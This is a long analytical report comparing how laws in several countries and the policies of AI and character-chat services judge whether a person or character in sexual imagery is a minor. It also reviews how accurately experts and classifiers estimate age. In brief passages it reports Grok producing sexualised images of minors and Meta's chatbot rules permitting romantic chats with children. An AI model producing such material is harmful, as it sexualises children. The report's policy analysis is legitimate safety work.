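Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or service for creating child sexual abuse images. In England and Wales, these images include the drawings that the 2009 Act prohibits. The section was not yet in force in August 2026. It applies to things "made or adapted" for that use, so a general-purpose image service should fall outside it, although courts will have to decide how much modification counts as adapting.

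### Britain's new offence on adults presented as children

The 1978 Act did not cover photographs or films of real adults playing children, because the person shown is an adult. In February 2025 a review of pornography led by Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer, proposed making such material illegal. Ministers tabled an amendment to do so on 10 April 2026 and announced it in the UK government's *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography*. The bill became law on 29 April, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

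The offence has been in force since 6 November 2026, according to the law firm PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). It applies in England and Wales but not in Scotland or Northern Ireland, as IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* explains. The maximum sentence is three years in prison for possession and five for publication.

The offence applies to a pornographic image if a reasonable person would think it explicitly and realistically shows sexual activity between real people, at least one of whom is, or is pretending to be, under 16. The reasonable person also considers any sound or information that comes with the image, such as a caption. PCB Byrne points out that a generated image can qualify if its subjects would seem real to a reasonable person.

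The age limit of 16 makes the offence narrower than the ministers' phrase "adults roleplaying as children" suggests, since it leaves out an adult who plays a 17-year-old. The Act also excludes pretence that is "fanciful". The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on the human rights implications, gives the example of someone who is "clearly an adult" and whose only marker of childhood is a school uniform. That phrase resembles the clearly-adult standard of AI services, but doubt has the opposite effect in court, where it helps the defendant because the prosecution must prove that a reasonable person would think the subject was, or was pretending to be, under 16.

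Real age still matters for the people in the picture. A performer who keeps a film of themselves has a defence if nobody in it was under 16 and nobody suffered non-consensual harm. Viewers and websites have no such defence, even if they hold passport copies proving every performer's age. The American court rejected a similar result in 2002. The Home Office argues that such images could normalise abuse, but concedes there is only "limited evidence" that watching them leads directly to offences against children.

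The Online Safety Act will not require websites to act on the new offence straight away. Ofcom must first update its codes of practice, and plans to consult on the changes in the first half of 2027, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which summarises a Guardian report.

### The European Union: an exemption for real adults

The EU's directive on child sexual abuse, from December 2011, requires each member state to create offences but leaves it some choices. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, still lists it under its original number, as *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), although the corrected number is 2011/93.

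The directive defines a child as anyone under 18. Its definition of illegal material includes sexually explicit material that depicts "any person appearing to be a child", which covers adults who look younger than 18. But Article 5(7) lets each member state decide whether to punish such cases if the person was in fact 18 or older when depicted. A sexually explicit film with a 20-year-old who looks 16 can therefore be legal in one member state and illegal in another.

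That exemption fits an invented person badly, because such a person was not "in fact" any age when the picture was made. Generated images fit better into another category in the directive, "realistic images of a child". The directive gives courts no test for whether an imaginary person is a child, and appearance is the obvious evidence. The word "realistic" excludes most cartoons, but the directive sets only minimum rules, so a member state may ban more.

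The European Commission proposed a replacement for the 2011 directive, known as the recast, in February 2024. The Council, which represents the governments, agreed its negotiating position that December, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025. The Commission's text, as EU Monitor reproduces it, replaces the term "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material" but keeps the words "appearing to be a child". In September 2026, EUR-Lex still listed the 2011 directive as in force.

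### Canada and Australia

Canada's Criminal Code covers sexual images of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this includes imaginary people and drawings. The court also held that the test is objective, so judges ask whether a reasonable observer would see the person as under 18, whatever the artist intended.

The Code also comes close to requiring checks. Someone charged with making such an image cannot rely on a belief that the person was an adult, and was depicted as one, unless they took all reasonable steps to find out the person's age and to ensure that the image did not depict an adult as a minor. A challenge age for the people in pictures is an obvious candidate for one of these steps.

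Australia's federal Criminal Code covers sexual material showing a person, or a representation of a person, who "is, or appears to be," under 18, if reasonable people would find it offensive in all the circumstances. The US Supreme Court struck down nearly the same wording. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales court held that a cartoon character can count as a person.

### One picture under each test

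Suppose an AI service generates a realistic sexual image of an invented person. The prompt gives her age as 19, but some viewers think she looks 16.

| Law | Question for the court | Does the stated age help? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 clause | Would an ordinary person conclude that this is an actual minor? | Not by itself | Probably no offence if viewers are divided, but obscenity law may still apply |
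| England and Wales, 1978 Act | Is the predominant impression that she is under 18? | Not by itself | Uncertain, because the jury decides by looking |
| England and Wales, 2026 Act | Would a reasonable person think that she is, or is pretending to be, under 16? | Yes, if it accompanies the image | Probably no offence, since 16 is not under 16 |
| EU, 2011 directive | Is this a realistic image of a child? | Depends on national law | Uncertain |
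| Canada | Would a reasonable observer see her as under 18? | Not by itself | Uncertain |
| Australia | Does she appear to be under 18, and is the image offensive to reasonable people? | Not by itself | Uncertain |

The result depends on how many viewers "some" means. If one viewer in ten takes her for 16, a jury is unlikely to be sure that she looks like a child. If nine in ten do, the stated age of 19 will probably not help outside the 2026 Act, which has a lower age limit anyway. The 2026 Act adds nothing to the 1978 Act here, because a realistic image that gives the impression of a 16-year-old is already illegal under the older Act if it is indecent.

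If the same character is a drawing, the results differ more. In the United States, the 2003 clause no longer applies, and the main question is whether the drawing is obscene. In England and Wales, the jury applies the same test of impression, but the picture must also meet the other requirements of the 2009 Act. Canadian and Australian courts ask the same questions as before. In the EU, the directive does not cover plainly unrealistic drawings, which are left to national law.

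### Where a margin reduces legal risk

A margin matters most legally for realistic images of invented people in Britain, Canada and Australia, where the law goes by apparent age. The service is then trying to predict how old the character would look to a court. If viewers' estimates vary as in the earlier bell-curve example, about 39% of viewers will think a character is under 18 when the average estimate is 19, compared with about 2% when it is 25. The margin also protects users, because English courts have held that causing an image to appear on a screen can count as "making" it.

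In the United States, the margin matters less for such images, because the 2003 clause covers only those that an ordinary viewer would think show an actual minor, and a defendant can still defend the case by proving that no actual minor was used to make them. American law gives a service even less reason to have a margin for drawings, because making a character look older does not make an obscene drawing legal, and a drawing of a young-looking character can be lawful. An American service that refuses non-obscene drawings of characters who look 20 is applying its own policy.

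For unaltered photographs of real people, the law uses the person's real age, so evidence of their date of birth protects both them and the service better than a wider safety margin would.

None of these laws sets a challenge age for the person in a picture, as Scottish licensing law does for a customer. Even where the law goes by apparent age, the limit is 18, or 16 under the new British offence, and each company chooses how large a margin to keep above it. A service that offers one model worldwide may find it simplest to apply the Canadian test everywhere. Its American users would then face a margin that American law does not require.

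## What do the rules of generative AI services say?

The large AI companies ban sexual content about minors, but their published rules rarely cover characters who may or may not be minors. Some smaller services that host AI characters disregard a stated age of 18 if the character looks younger, and expect creators to make it unmistakable that a character is an adult. None of these rules gives an age above 18, so AI services have no published equivalent of the age of 25 that shops use.

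### Bans that do not address doubt

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has the least detailed rule. It now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August 2026, bans "Sexualizing or exploiting children". An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, used almost the same words. A ban of this kind was already in place when Grok produced sexualised images of minors, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported. The current policy does not define a child, mention fictional characters or explain how to treat an adult who looks young.

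That gap matters less than it seems for real people, because SpaceXSI also bans pornographic likenesses of people and any alteration that puts a real person in a sexual context. The policy forbids asking for a sexual version of an uploaded photograph, whether the person in it is 16 or 46. Age matters mainly for invented people, and the policy's only guidance there is the single phrase about children. But the policy also requires users to obey local law, so a Canadian user still has to consider how old a reasonable observer would think the character is.

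OpenAI (2025) is clearer about fiction. The 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bans sexual content involving minors "whether fictional or real". In the worked example, the request gives no age but describes one character as a high-school freshman, which in the United States usually means 14 or 15. The model should refuse and offer to write about the subject without sexual detail. A school year can therefore be enough to treat a character as a minor. But this is an easy case because nothing in the request suggests an adult, and OpenAI gives no rule for conflicting clues. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles on how the model should treat users aged 13 to 17, which is a separate matter from the age of a character.

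OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), published that September, describes the company's usage policies at the time as banning the sexualisation of "anyone under 18 years old". A newer version of those policies, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood on 26 November 2026, also bans sexualising minors "including in fictional settings" and defines a minor as anyone under 18, whatever the local law.

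For an invented character, however, "under 18" could mean at least three things: the text gives an age below 18, the character looks younger than 18, or the story makes sense only if the character is a child. Neither company says which of these counts, or what to do when one points to an adult and another to a minor. Their models may well refuse doubtful cases anyway.

In August 2025, a Reuters investigation found that an internal Meta document let the company's chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, which carried the story, shows that one limit on how a chatbot could describe a child applied to those under 13, so the document did set an age threshold, but below 18. Meta's spokesman told Reuters that the passages were errors and that the company had removed them. By that September, according to TechBriefly's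 *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025), new guidelines barred romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. As reported, this test depends on the user's age and the role they request, so it doesn't cover a user who asks for an adult and gets a picture of someone who looks 15.

### Banning all sexual content removes most of the age question

A company can avoid most judgements about a character's age by refusing sexual content about adults too. Anthropic bans all sexually explicit content, including erotic chat. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) bans "Sexually explicit content" and, separately, anything related to child sexual abuse. A request for explicit content about a character who might be 17 or 22 therefore breaks either company's rules, whatever the character's age.

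The cost rule also leads to this approach if no number of refused adults could outweigh one wrongful pass, though neither policy gives that as its reason. The approach treats adults the same whether they look 19 or 60, so it places no special burden on those who look young.

Some cases still require a judgement about age. Google may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations". OpenAI's models should not write erotica by default, but the company allows for artistic, historical and other contexts. If a novelist qualifies for an artistic exception, a person or a system still has to decide whether the characters are adults.

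Editing and translation raise the same problem. OpenAI lets its models translate or correct sexual text that a user supplies, because it reasons that the user already has the text and a translation adds little risk. The exception is sexual content involving minors. If a translator pastes in a passage from a novel and the heroine's age is unclear, the model will translate it or refuse depending on whether it classifies her as an adult.

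Bans on sexualising minors also cover material that isn't explicit. A non-explicit love scene may be acceptable if the characters are adults but unacceptable if one of them is 16. So even a service that never produces explicit material needs to decide how to treat age in romantic or suggestive material. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* notes that its model Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video, so a character's apparent age in Claude's output will usually come from words.

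OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 says the company was exploring how to let adults generate erotica, after many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode". The ban on content involving minors is a root-level rule, which neither developers nor users can change. The rule against erotica is one level lower, and OpenAI can relax it for particular products. While both rules apply, the model can use the second to refuse erotica about a character who might be a minor, without deciding whether the character is an adult. If OpenAI relaxed the second rule, the response in every such case would depend on whether the character was an adult.

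### When the youngest clue decides

JanitorAI is an adults-only site where people write AI characters for others to chat with. It allows sexual content about adults, so its rules have to distinguish adults from minors. JanitorAI's *Minor Related Content*, last updated on 15 June 2026, states that the site will remove a picture that appears to show someone under 18 "regardless of any adult age coding", so a stated age of 18 or more does not exempt it.

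JanitorAI also requires pictures and text to "clearly, consistently, and unambiguously" establish that every character is an adult, including the persona a user adopts. The site treats a character as under age if the creator leaves the age out, describes it vaguely or includes details that contradict it, such as compulsory schooling, supervision by "adults" or the word "teenager". Doubtful cases are decided against the creator, who is responsible for making every part of the character consistent.

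JanitorAI also counts an adult age only if the creator enters it in the personality or scenario field. JanitorAI says the system does not reliably retain the title, tags or opening message, so an age given only there does not count. The requirement guards against software errors as well as creator errors, since a model that no longer has the character's age in its context could write the character as younger.

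ISEKAI ZERO, a platform for interactive stories with AI characters, has similar rules. Its undated *Content Creator Guide* requires characters in adult stories to be "clearly depicted as adults (18+) in both appearance and description", with an adult-looking face as well as an adult body. Claiming that a character is 1,000 years old does not exempt it, and the same standard applies to goblins, goddesses and every art style. The guide also forbids realistic images of people, including generated ones, so moderators apply the standard to drawings and other stylised art.

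ISEKAI ZERO says that appearance and mental capacity decide a character's age, "not declared age in descriptions". That is true in only one direction. The same guide counts any character under 18 as under age, so a character drawn as a 30-year-old and described as 16 would fail as well. JanitorAI also bans characters whom the text describes as minors. On both sites, the clue that points to the youngest age prevails:

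age used = the lowest of stated age, apparent age and the age that the setting implies

(Both sites add mental capacity as a further clue, and treat a character with a child's mind as a minor at any stated age.)

Refusing a character when any one clue suggests a minor creates a safety margin without raising the age limit above 18, because each extra clue is another possible reason to refuse an adult character. Suppose a service checks the picture, the description and the setting, and each check wrongly flags 10% of adult characters. If the errors are independent, 73% of adult characters pass all three checks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and the service wrongly refuses the other 27%. Wrongful passes fall by a larger factor than wrongful refusals rise. If each check misses 30% of characters depicted as minors, only 2.7% pass all three. In practice both effects will be smaller because the clues overlap,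 since a creator who draws a young-looking character often describes one too.

For characters from existing books, games and shows, the age in the original work also matters. JanitorAI allows creators to write an older version of a character who was a minor in the original, but changing the stated age is "insufficient" by itself. The pictures, history and circumstances must all fit an adult, or the site treats the character as the original minor. Creators cannot do this with a real person under 18. Someone who is 16 in real life remains 16 under the rule, whatever the text or picture suggests. Real age is therefore decisive for real people, as it is in most of the law on unaltered photographs.

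### Youthful themes with a known adult

Fanvue, where creators sell subscriptions to their content, also hosts characters that are entirely computer-generated. Fanvue's *Underage Role-Play & Implied Minor Content*, another undated page, begins its list of bans with "Even if you're over 18". In sexual content, creators may not present themselves as teenagers, use props such as school uniforms or teddy bears, or advertise that they have "just turned 18". They may not use filters that make a face look younger. The same limits apply to fully generated characters.

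Neither stated age nor real age exempts a creator from this rule, because Fanvue objects to the theme. A creator can break the rule even if Fanvue knows that the performer is 27. This differs from a challenge age, which guards against mistakes about age. For a generated character, however, the theme is also evidence of age, because the character has no birth date.

Fanvue justifies the rule by claiming that such content is criminal in Britain, the United States, the European Union and Canada even when the performer is an adult. This overstates the law. Britain's 2026 offence does not cover someone who is clearly an adult and merely wears a school uniform, and American law gives a defence if everyone shown was an adult. Fanvue's position on filters has stronger legal support, since an altered photograph may count as a pseudo-photograph in England.

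The page also mentions payment processors, which suggests a commercial reason for going further than the law. Creators who are unsure whether their content is allowed can ask Fanvue to review it before they publish it. None of the other services explicitly offers this in its rules. It is an easy way to settle a doubtful case, though the creator still depends on a reviewer's impression.

### Three requests in which the age is unclear

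Suppose three users each want sexual content about an invented character. The first gives no age. The second says the character is 18 and at secondary school. The third says the character is several centuries old, but the picture shows someone who looks very young. The table shows the outcome for each request under the written rules, though a model or moderator may be stricter in practice.

| Service | No age given | 18 and at secondary school | Centuries old, drawn as young |
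|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXSI | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| OpenAI | Refused by default as erotica, with no rule on missing ages | Refused by default, with no rule on whether 18 or the school prevails | Refused by default, with no rule on appearance |
| Anthropic and Google | Refused if explicit | Refused if explicit | Refused if explicit |
| JanitorAI | Treated as under age | Treated as under age | Image removed |
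| ISEKAI ZERO | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Fanvue | Depends on appearance and theme | Barred | Barred if the character is childlike |

JanitorAI and ISEKAI ZERO can refuse characters with no stated age because character creators fill in a profile, where adding an age takes seconds. The same rule would work badly in a general chatbot. Novels seldom give every character's age, and a model that treated every character without a stated age as a minor would refuse a request about two married accountants. A general-purpose service needs to infer age from context, such as the school year in OpenAI's example.

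The hardest case is an 18-year-old character who is still at school, because real pupils can be 18. In England, pupils turn 18 during their last year of school, so many are adults by the summer. JanitorAI counts schooling "typical of minors" as a contradiction of the stated age, although it can be consistent with being 18. ISEKAI ZERO gives a better argument, about the setting instead of the character. If the final-year students are 18, those in the years below must be 17, 16 and 15, so the story takes place among minors. Its guide therefore accepts a college or academy only if the youngest students are at least 18, and moderators look at the uniforms and lessons depicted instead of relying on what the creator calls the institution.

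That argument supports keeping sexual content out of a school setting, but it doesn't show that the 18-year-old is a minor. A rule that explicitly banned sexual content in school settings would be easier to defend than one that treats the character as underage. It would also allow the same character in a story set at a university or at work.

The centuries-old character's stated age may be true within the story, but anyone can type a large number without changing what viewers see. The rule that appearance prevails also matches the law in Canada and England. It is harder to apply in milder cases, such as an elf who looks 19 to one moderator and 16 to another, where the outcome depends on the word "clearly".

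### What follows from a doubtful case

The consequences range from a refusal to a report to the authorities, and the more serious ones call for more certainty. By the cost rule, a service can be right to refuse a character who has only a 10% chance of counting as a minor. If it also banned and reported every user who asked for such a character, it would be wrong about nine users in ten. A clearly-adult standard can therefore make sense for refusing content but be far too strict for punishing people.

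ISEKAI ZERO gives creators guidance and a chance to revise characters whose age looks ambiguous. It permanently bans, without appeal, creators who ignore the guidance or sexualise a plainly underage character, and it reports to the police where the law requires it. It also allows youthful-looking characters in stories that block sexual content. JanitorAI does not allow characters it considers underage in main roles, even in innocent stories, so a creator whose adult character is wrongly refused loses the whole character. If both companies consider it equally bad to approve an underage character by mistake, JanitorAI has a reason to use a narrower safety margin than ISEKAI ZERO, but nothing in their wording suggests that it does.

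JanitorAI has become stricter. In October 2025, its *Content Guidelines* said that staff would replace a young-looking picture with a placeholder and give the creator 24 hours to supply another, even though "any doubt" about age already counted as a violation. The June 2026 version says that the site will remove the picture and mentions no period for corrections. It also says that the site will immediately and permanently ban users for any sexual content involving a character it considers a minor. The page treats a missing age as under age "for enforcement purposes". The more sensible reading is that a missing age leads only to removal, the one penalty mentioned in that passage, but in theory a creator who forgot to enter a 40-year-old character's age could be banned.

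The large companies state their penalties more clearly than they define the offence. OpenAI bans anyone who tries to generate child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that collects such reports. Software flags suspected abuse for trained staff to review. SpaceXSI can suspend or close accounts and reports suspected material to NCMEC. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company notifies users after a confirmed violation and imposes restrictions after repeated ones.

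Anthropic can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts, and it reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Because it bans all explicit content, a character's age does not affect whether the model should refuse, but it does affect the consequences for the user. Explicit text about two adults may bring a warning, whereas similar material about a child may lead to a report. Age therefore has to be judged after the decision to refuse, when a mistake harms the user more.

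Under Anthropic's guidance, developers who build products on its models are also "responsible for implementing appropriate safeguards". If a developer accepts uploaded pictures, it has to choose how to handle people in them who look about 18. OpenAI notifies developers when their users try to create abuse material and bans developers who fail to deal with a persistent problem.

### What "clearly" means as a number

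None of these rules gives a number above 18 as the minimum age that a character must be or appear to be. A company may use one internally, and any program that scores pictures for age must have a cutoff, but users cannot see it. The nearest thing to a published number is the word "teenager", which JanitorAI treats as contradicting an adult age and Fanvue bars in sexual content. People aged 18 and 19 are teenagers, so the boundary is in effect 20 for descriptions that use the word. Describing a character as "a 19-year-old adult" avoids the word, but the character may still fail the other conditions.

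The other margins are stated in words, so their width depends on how the reader interprets them. "Clearly adult" could mean that nearly all viewers would judge the character to be 18 or over. This interpretation suits an invented person because it depends only on viewers' judgments, not on a true age. If viewers' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, as in the earlier examples, each percentage chosen for "nearly all" corresponds to a particular average apparent age.

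| Share of viewers who must see an adult | Average apparent age needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 |
| 75% | 20.4 |
| 90% | 22.5 |
| 95% | 23.8 |
| 99% | 26.1 |

Two moderators can honestly claim to follow the same rule even if one applies a margin of about two years, because they think 75% is enough, and the other applies a margin of eight, because they want 99%.

Suppose these two moderators each make one estimate of the age of a character whose average apparent age is 23, and compare it with a personal cutoff, 20.4 for one and 26.1 for the other. They will reach different decisions about 67% of the time. If the service told both to use 25, they would still disagree about 41% of the time because their estimates would differ. Pictures can help make the estimates more consistent. ISEKAI ZERO publishes examples of characters it has rejected, with a short reason for each, and moderators and creators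 can compare new characters with them. The examples would be more useful alongside young-looking characters that had passed, since rejected ones alone do not show where the boundary lies.

Verbal rules hinder outside checking more than they hinder consistency. Anyone can score an audit visit under Challenge 25 by noting whether the cashier asked the 19-year-old buyer for proof of age. If an AI service allows a character who looks 21, an outsider cannot tell whether the service broke its rule or interprets "clearly" narrowly. Ofcom could criticise services that estimated users' ages without a challenge age because it could establish whether they had set one. Outsiders can check only the simple parts of the verbal rules, such as whether a profile states an age in the right field or sets a story in a school.

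Global News, which carried the Reuters story, reported that Meta admitted its enforcement had been inconsistent and declined to provide the updated rules document.

The law also restricts testing. In Britain's alcohol tests, officials could send a 16-year-old into a shop and count the sales. The equivalent test of an AI model would be to request forbidden images and count how many it produces, but OpenAI points out that American law forbids trying to make a model produce child sexual abuse material, even as a simulation. A service could instead test the age judgement separately, by giving its moderators or software non-sexual pictures of people whose ages it knows and publishing how often they mistake a 17-year-old for an adult.

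## How reliably can experts and software tell a young adult from a minor in a picture?

Almost anyone can see that a six-year-old in a photograph is a child. It is much harder to tell whether someone is a minor when they are between about 15 and their early twenties, and even specialists in child development get it wrong. OpenAI reported in 2024 that one of its programs recognised nearly 98% of realistic pictures of children, but it did not say how many of those children were 16 or 17.

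### Doctors who took adults for minors

Sixteen paediatric endocrinologists, doctors who specialise in children's growth and puberty, each judged from pictures whether ten women were under 18. The women were all adults, and the pictures came from legal pornography sites that promoted their performers' youthful looks. The doctors wrongly judged the woman to be under 18 in 69% of the 160 judgements.

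That rate does not apply to adult women in general, because the test used only women who looked young. It is also uncertain, because the 160 judgements concerned only ten women, and another ten might have given a different result. If the doctors mostly agreed about each woman, the margin of error is close to 30 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 points if all 160 judgements were independent.

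None of the ten was a minor, so the test measured only how often doctors mistook adults for minors. A doctor who answered "adult" every time would have had a perfect score, so the result doesn't show how often the same doctors would mistake a 17-year-old for an adult.

The test results limit what a doctor's opinion can prove. Suppose a court sees a picture like those in the test and initially thinks the woman is as likely to be a minor as an adult. If doctors recognised every real minor, which is a generous assumption, they would answer "under 18" for 100 out of 100 minors, but also for 69 out of 100 young-looking adults. That answer should raise the court's estimate of the probability that she is a minor from 50% to 59% (100 ÷ 169). If doctors miss some minors, the estimate should rise by less.

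Medical training may not help much either. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier comparison in which forensic pathologists, paediatricians, gynaecologists and laypeople judged whether physically mature people in pictures were under 18. Both the medical experts and the laypeople did badly, and the experts did no better.

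Results for faces are more encouraging. In one test, experts who estimated age from pictures of faces had a mean absolute error of 1.63 years, and an automated method did slightly better. Poorer image quality made no significant difference. But the conclusion covers faces only up to the age of 18, so it does not show how often experts mistake a 20-year-old for a 17-year-old. Even with an average error this small, if the experts' errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, they would judge a 17-year-old to be 18 or over about 31% of the time.

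Some forensic doctors who advise courts accept that estimating age from pictures alone is difficult and sometimes impossible. They argue that a rough estimate can still be useful if the expert explains its limits, and that it may keep laypeople from deciding too hastily. This argument is good when the person is plainly a young child, since an adult is unlikely to be mistaken for one. It is much weaker when the person might be 17 or 21, because a rough estimate includes both ages.

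### Why signs of puberty cannot mark the age of 18

Most people complete puberty before they turn 18, and afterwards there is little physical change that a doctor could use to estimate age. A 16-year-old and a 20-year-old can both be physically mature, and their maturity doesn't show how long ago they reached it.

Knowing that a person has finished puberty does little to show whether they are 16 or 20. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people finish puberty at 15 on average, with a standard deviation of one year. Then 84% of 16-year-olds have finished, and so has almost everyone aged 20. If a doctor initially thinks the two ages equally likely, seeing that the person has finished puberty lowers the probability that they are 16 only from 50% to 46%.

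In this example, signs that puberty is incomplete would be far more informative, because only the 16-year-old could show them. In reality, a stage of development that expert witnesses often cite as evidence of being under 18 is also present in a substantial share of adult women. If, say, 40% of 16-year-olds and 20% of adults had such a sign, seeing it would raise the probability that the person is 16 from 50% to 67%, which is far too low for a criminal conviction.

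The timing of physical development varies between individuals and populations, and nutrition and obesity can affect it. A rule based on the average child will therefore consistently misjudge people who develop early or late.

The sixteen endocrinologists disagreed widely about which features mattered, but facial appearance was among those they considered most important. Specialists in puberty have no obvious advantage over anyone else in judging age from a face.

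Doctors face a related problem when they estimate the age of young migrants who have no papers. *The Use of Age Assessment in the Context of Child Migration* warns against relying on physical appearance to determine a child's age. Doctors can at least meet the person and take a history, while someone judging a picture sees only one pose under one set of lighting and can't ask questions.

### The performer who proved her age in court

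In a federal case in Puerto Rico, a customs officer, two immigration and customs agents and two paediatricians all took an adult performer for a minor. The defence lawyer, Héctor Ramos-Vega, described the case in The Federal Lawyer (2010). The customs officer had found the film in the bag of a traveller returning home to New York, and prosecutors charged the traveller with possessing and transporting child pornography. He faced between five and 20 years in prison, and probably deportation afterwards.

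At the trial, one paediatrician testified to being "100 percent sure" that the performer was under age. The defence had already identified the performer from public information and contacted her online. She came to court with documents and told the jury that she had been 19 when she made the film. The prosecutors asked for a recess and then moved to dismiss the charges.

This is the winning side's account of a single case, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. The agreement among the five observers is also less impressive than it looks, since the case reached a jury partly because everyone had made the same mistake. If the customs officer had thought she was an adult, there would have been no arrest, and if the paediatricians had thought so, there might have been no trial.

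The observers were also all judging the same appearance. If a woman of 19 looks 16 to most people, a second and third observer will mostly make the same mistake as the first. Their errors would have to be independent for extra opinions to help as much as one might expect: five observers who each had a 20% chance of misjudging someone would then all be wrong only about once in 3,000 cases. Her documents worked because they did not depend on her looks, whereas more observers would not have helped her and a wider safety margin would only have made her less likely to pass.

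The defendant was also lucky that the performer was well known and willing to travel. If the performer had been unknown, the jury would have had only the film and a doctor who claimed to be certain.

### When police have only the picture

British police analysts often have to estimate the age of the person in an image because nobody has identified that person, as Kloess and colleagues explain. The analyst's decision goes into a national database that recognises the same file when it turns up in another investigation. An adult wrongly recorded as a child could therefore be misclassified repeatedly without anyone reassessing the image.

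Kloess and colleagues examined how consistent such decisions are by comparing how four employees of a British police force and one experienced researcher independently classified images from a completed criminal case. Each pair of coders had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common. The coders agreed considerably but also disagreed considerably. In later group discussions, the police employees attributed the difficulty mainly to the developmental stage of the person shown and to ambiguity about the context.

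The coders gave a single yes-or-no answer on whether the image showed a child and whether it was indecent, so the comparison does not isolate age. Two coders could agree that someone was 16 and still give different answers because they disagreed about indecency.

Even high agreement would not have proved that the raters were accurate. Kloess and colleagues used kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each flag half the images at random will agree about half the time, and their kappa will be about zero. But if both consistently take 20-year-olds for 16-year-olds, they can agree perfectly and be wrong about every one of them, and only a test with known ages can reveal the error.

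### OpenAI's under-18 classifier of 2024

The most detailed figures from an AI developer here come from OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), a safety report on the company's video generator. For Sora, OpenAI built a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to predict whether text and images showed or mentioned someone under 18.

Sora refused to turn uploaded pictures of realistic minors into videos. If a written request involved a minor, Sora applied much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content. Other filters compared uploads with known abuse images and looked for sexual content involving minors, which OpenAI banned altogether.

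OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images. The shares in the last column follow from its counts.

| Type of image | Images tested | Labelled "child" | Share labelled "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |

For realistic people, the classifier wrongly passed 2.1% of the children and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the adults. OpenAI reported an accuracy of 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones, but its own counts give the reverse, so the two figures were probably swapped. By those counts, the error rate for realistic adults is nearly four times what the reported figure implies.

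OpenAI allowed animated, cartoon and sketched children in non-sexual videos, so it wanted this classifier to label them "not child". The 323 images labelled "child" in the row for fictitious children were therefore mistakes on the side of refusing. The row does not show how well software can tell a drawn minor from a drawn adult, because the classifier was not meant to do that.

The test's main weakness is that OpenAI did not give the subjects' ages. Separating toddlers from 50-year-olds is easy, so a classifier can score well overall and still do badly near 18. If a tenth of the realistic children, 159 of them, were 16 or 17, and that group included all 34 missed children, the classifier would have missed 21% of 16- and 17-year-olds while still scoring 97.9% overall. If a tenth of the adults were under 23, and that group included all the wrongly flagged adults, it would have wrongly flagged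 26% of those young adults. The real error rates near 18 could be lower, but the published figures do not rule out rates this high.

The mix of images in use also differs from that in the test, where more than half of the realistic images showed children. If one realistic upload in 100 showed a child, the classifier would flag about one child and 2.6 adults per 100 uploads, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be adults.

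OpenAI said that it had taken "a cautious approach to content involving minors" and that the classifier might occasionally flag adults by mistake. But the classifier flagged adults at nearly the same rate as it missed children, whereas one set to refuse in cases of doubt would normally flag adults far more often. The caution seems to have come from the rules around the classifier, such as refusing every upload that it labelled a realistic child. OpenAI did not mention any challenge age above 18.

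Checking video frame by frame may also add a safety margin, whatever age the rule sets, because a person could be judged by the frame in which they look youngest. Sora's output filters examined two frames per second, or 40 frames in a 20-second video. OpenAI did not publish the filters' error rate or explain how they combined results from different frames. If one flagged frame were enough to block a video, and each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filters would block 33% of acceptable 20-second videos. The figure would be lower in practice because the frames resemble each other.

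### What the 2026 reports measure instead

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT‑4o. It had previously relied on a separate series of models called DALL·E. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the new generator could produce photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones. By 2026 the company was describing a more general filter for its image products. Software first checks the user's request, then a "safety reasoning model" that can interpret both text and pictures checks any uploads and the finished image.

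OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports how often these filters caught forbidden images of all kinds in tests using prompts designed to produce them. In the standard mode, an automated grader found that 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules, and the filters caught 658 of those (96.1%). In "thinking" mode, where the system reasons before it draws, the filters caught 406 of 464 rule-breaking images (87.5%).

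Forbidden images that got through made up almost the same share of all images in both modes, just under 1%, so the lower figure does not mean that thinking mode was less safe. OpenAI explains that thinking mode turns many bad requests into harmless pictures, so fewer forbidden images reach the filters. Those that do may be harder to recognise. An age classifier's score also depends on how hard the test images are, and one tested on 17-year-olds will score worse than the same program tested on children of all ages.

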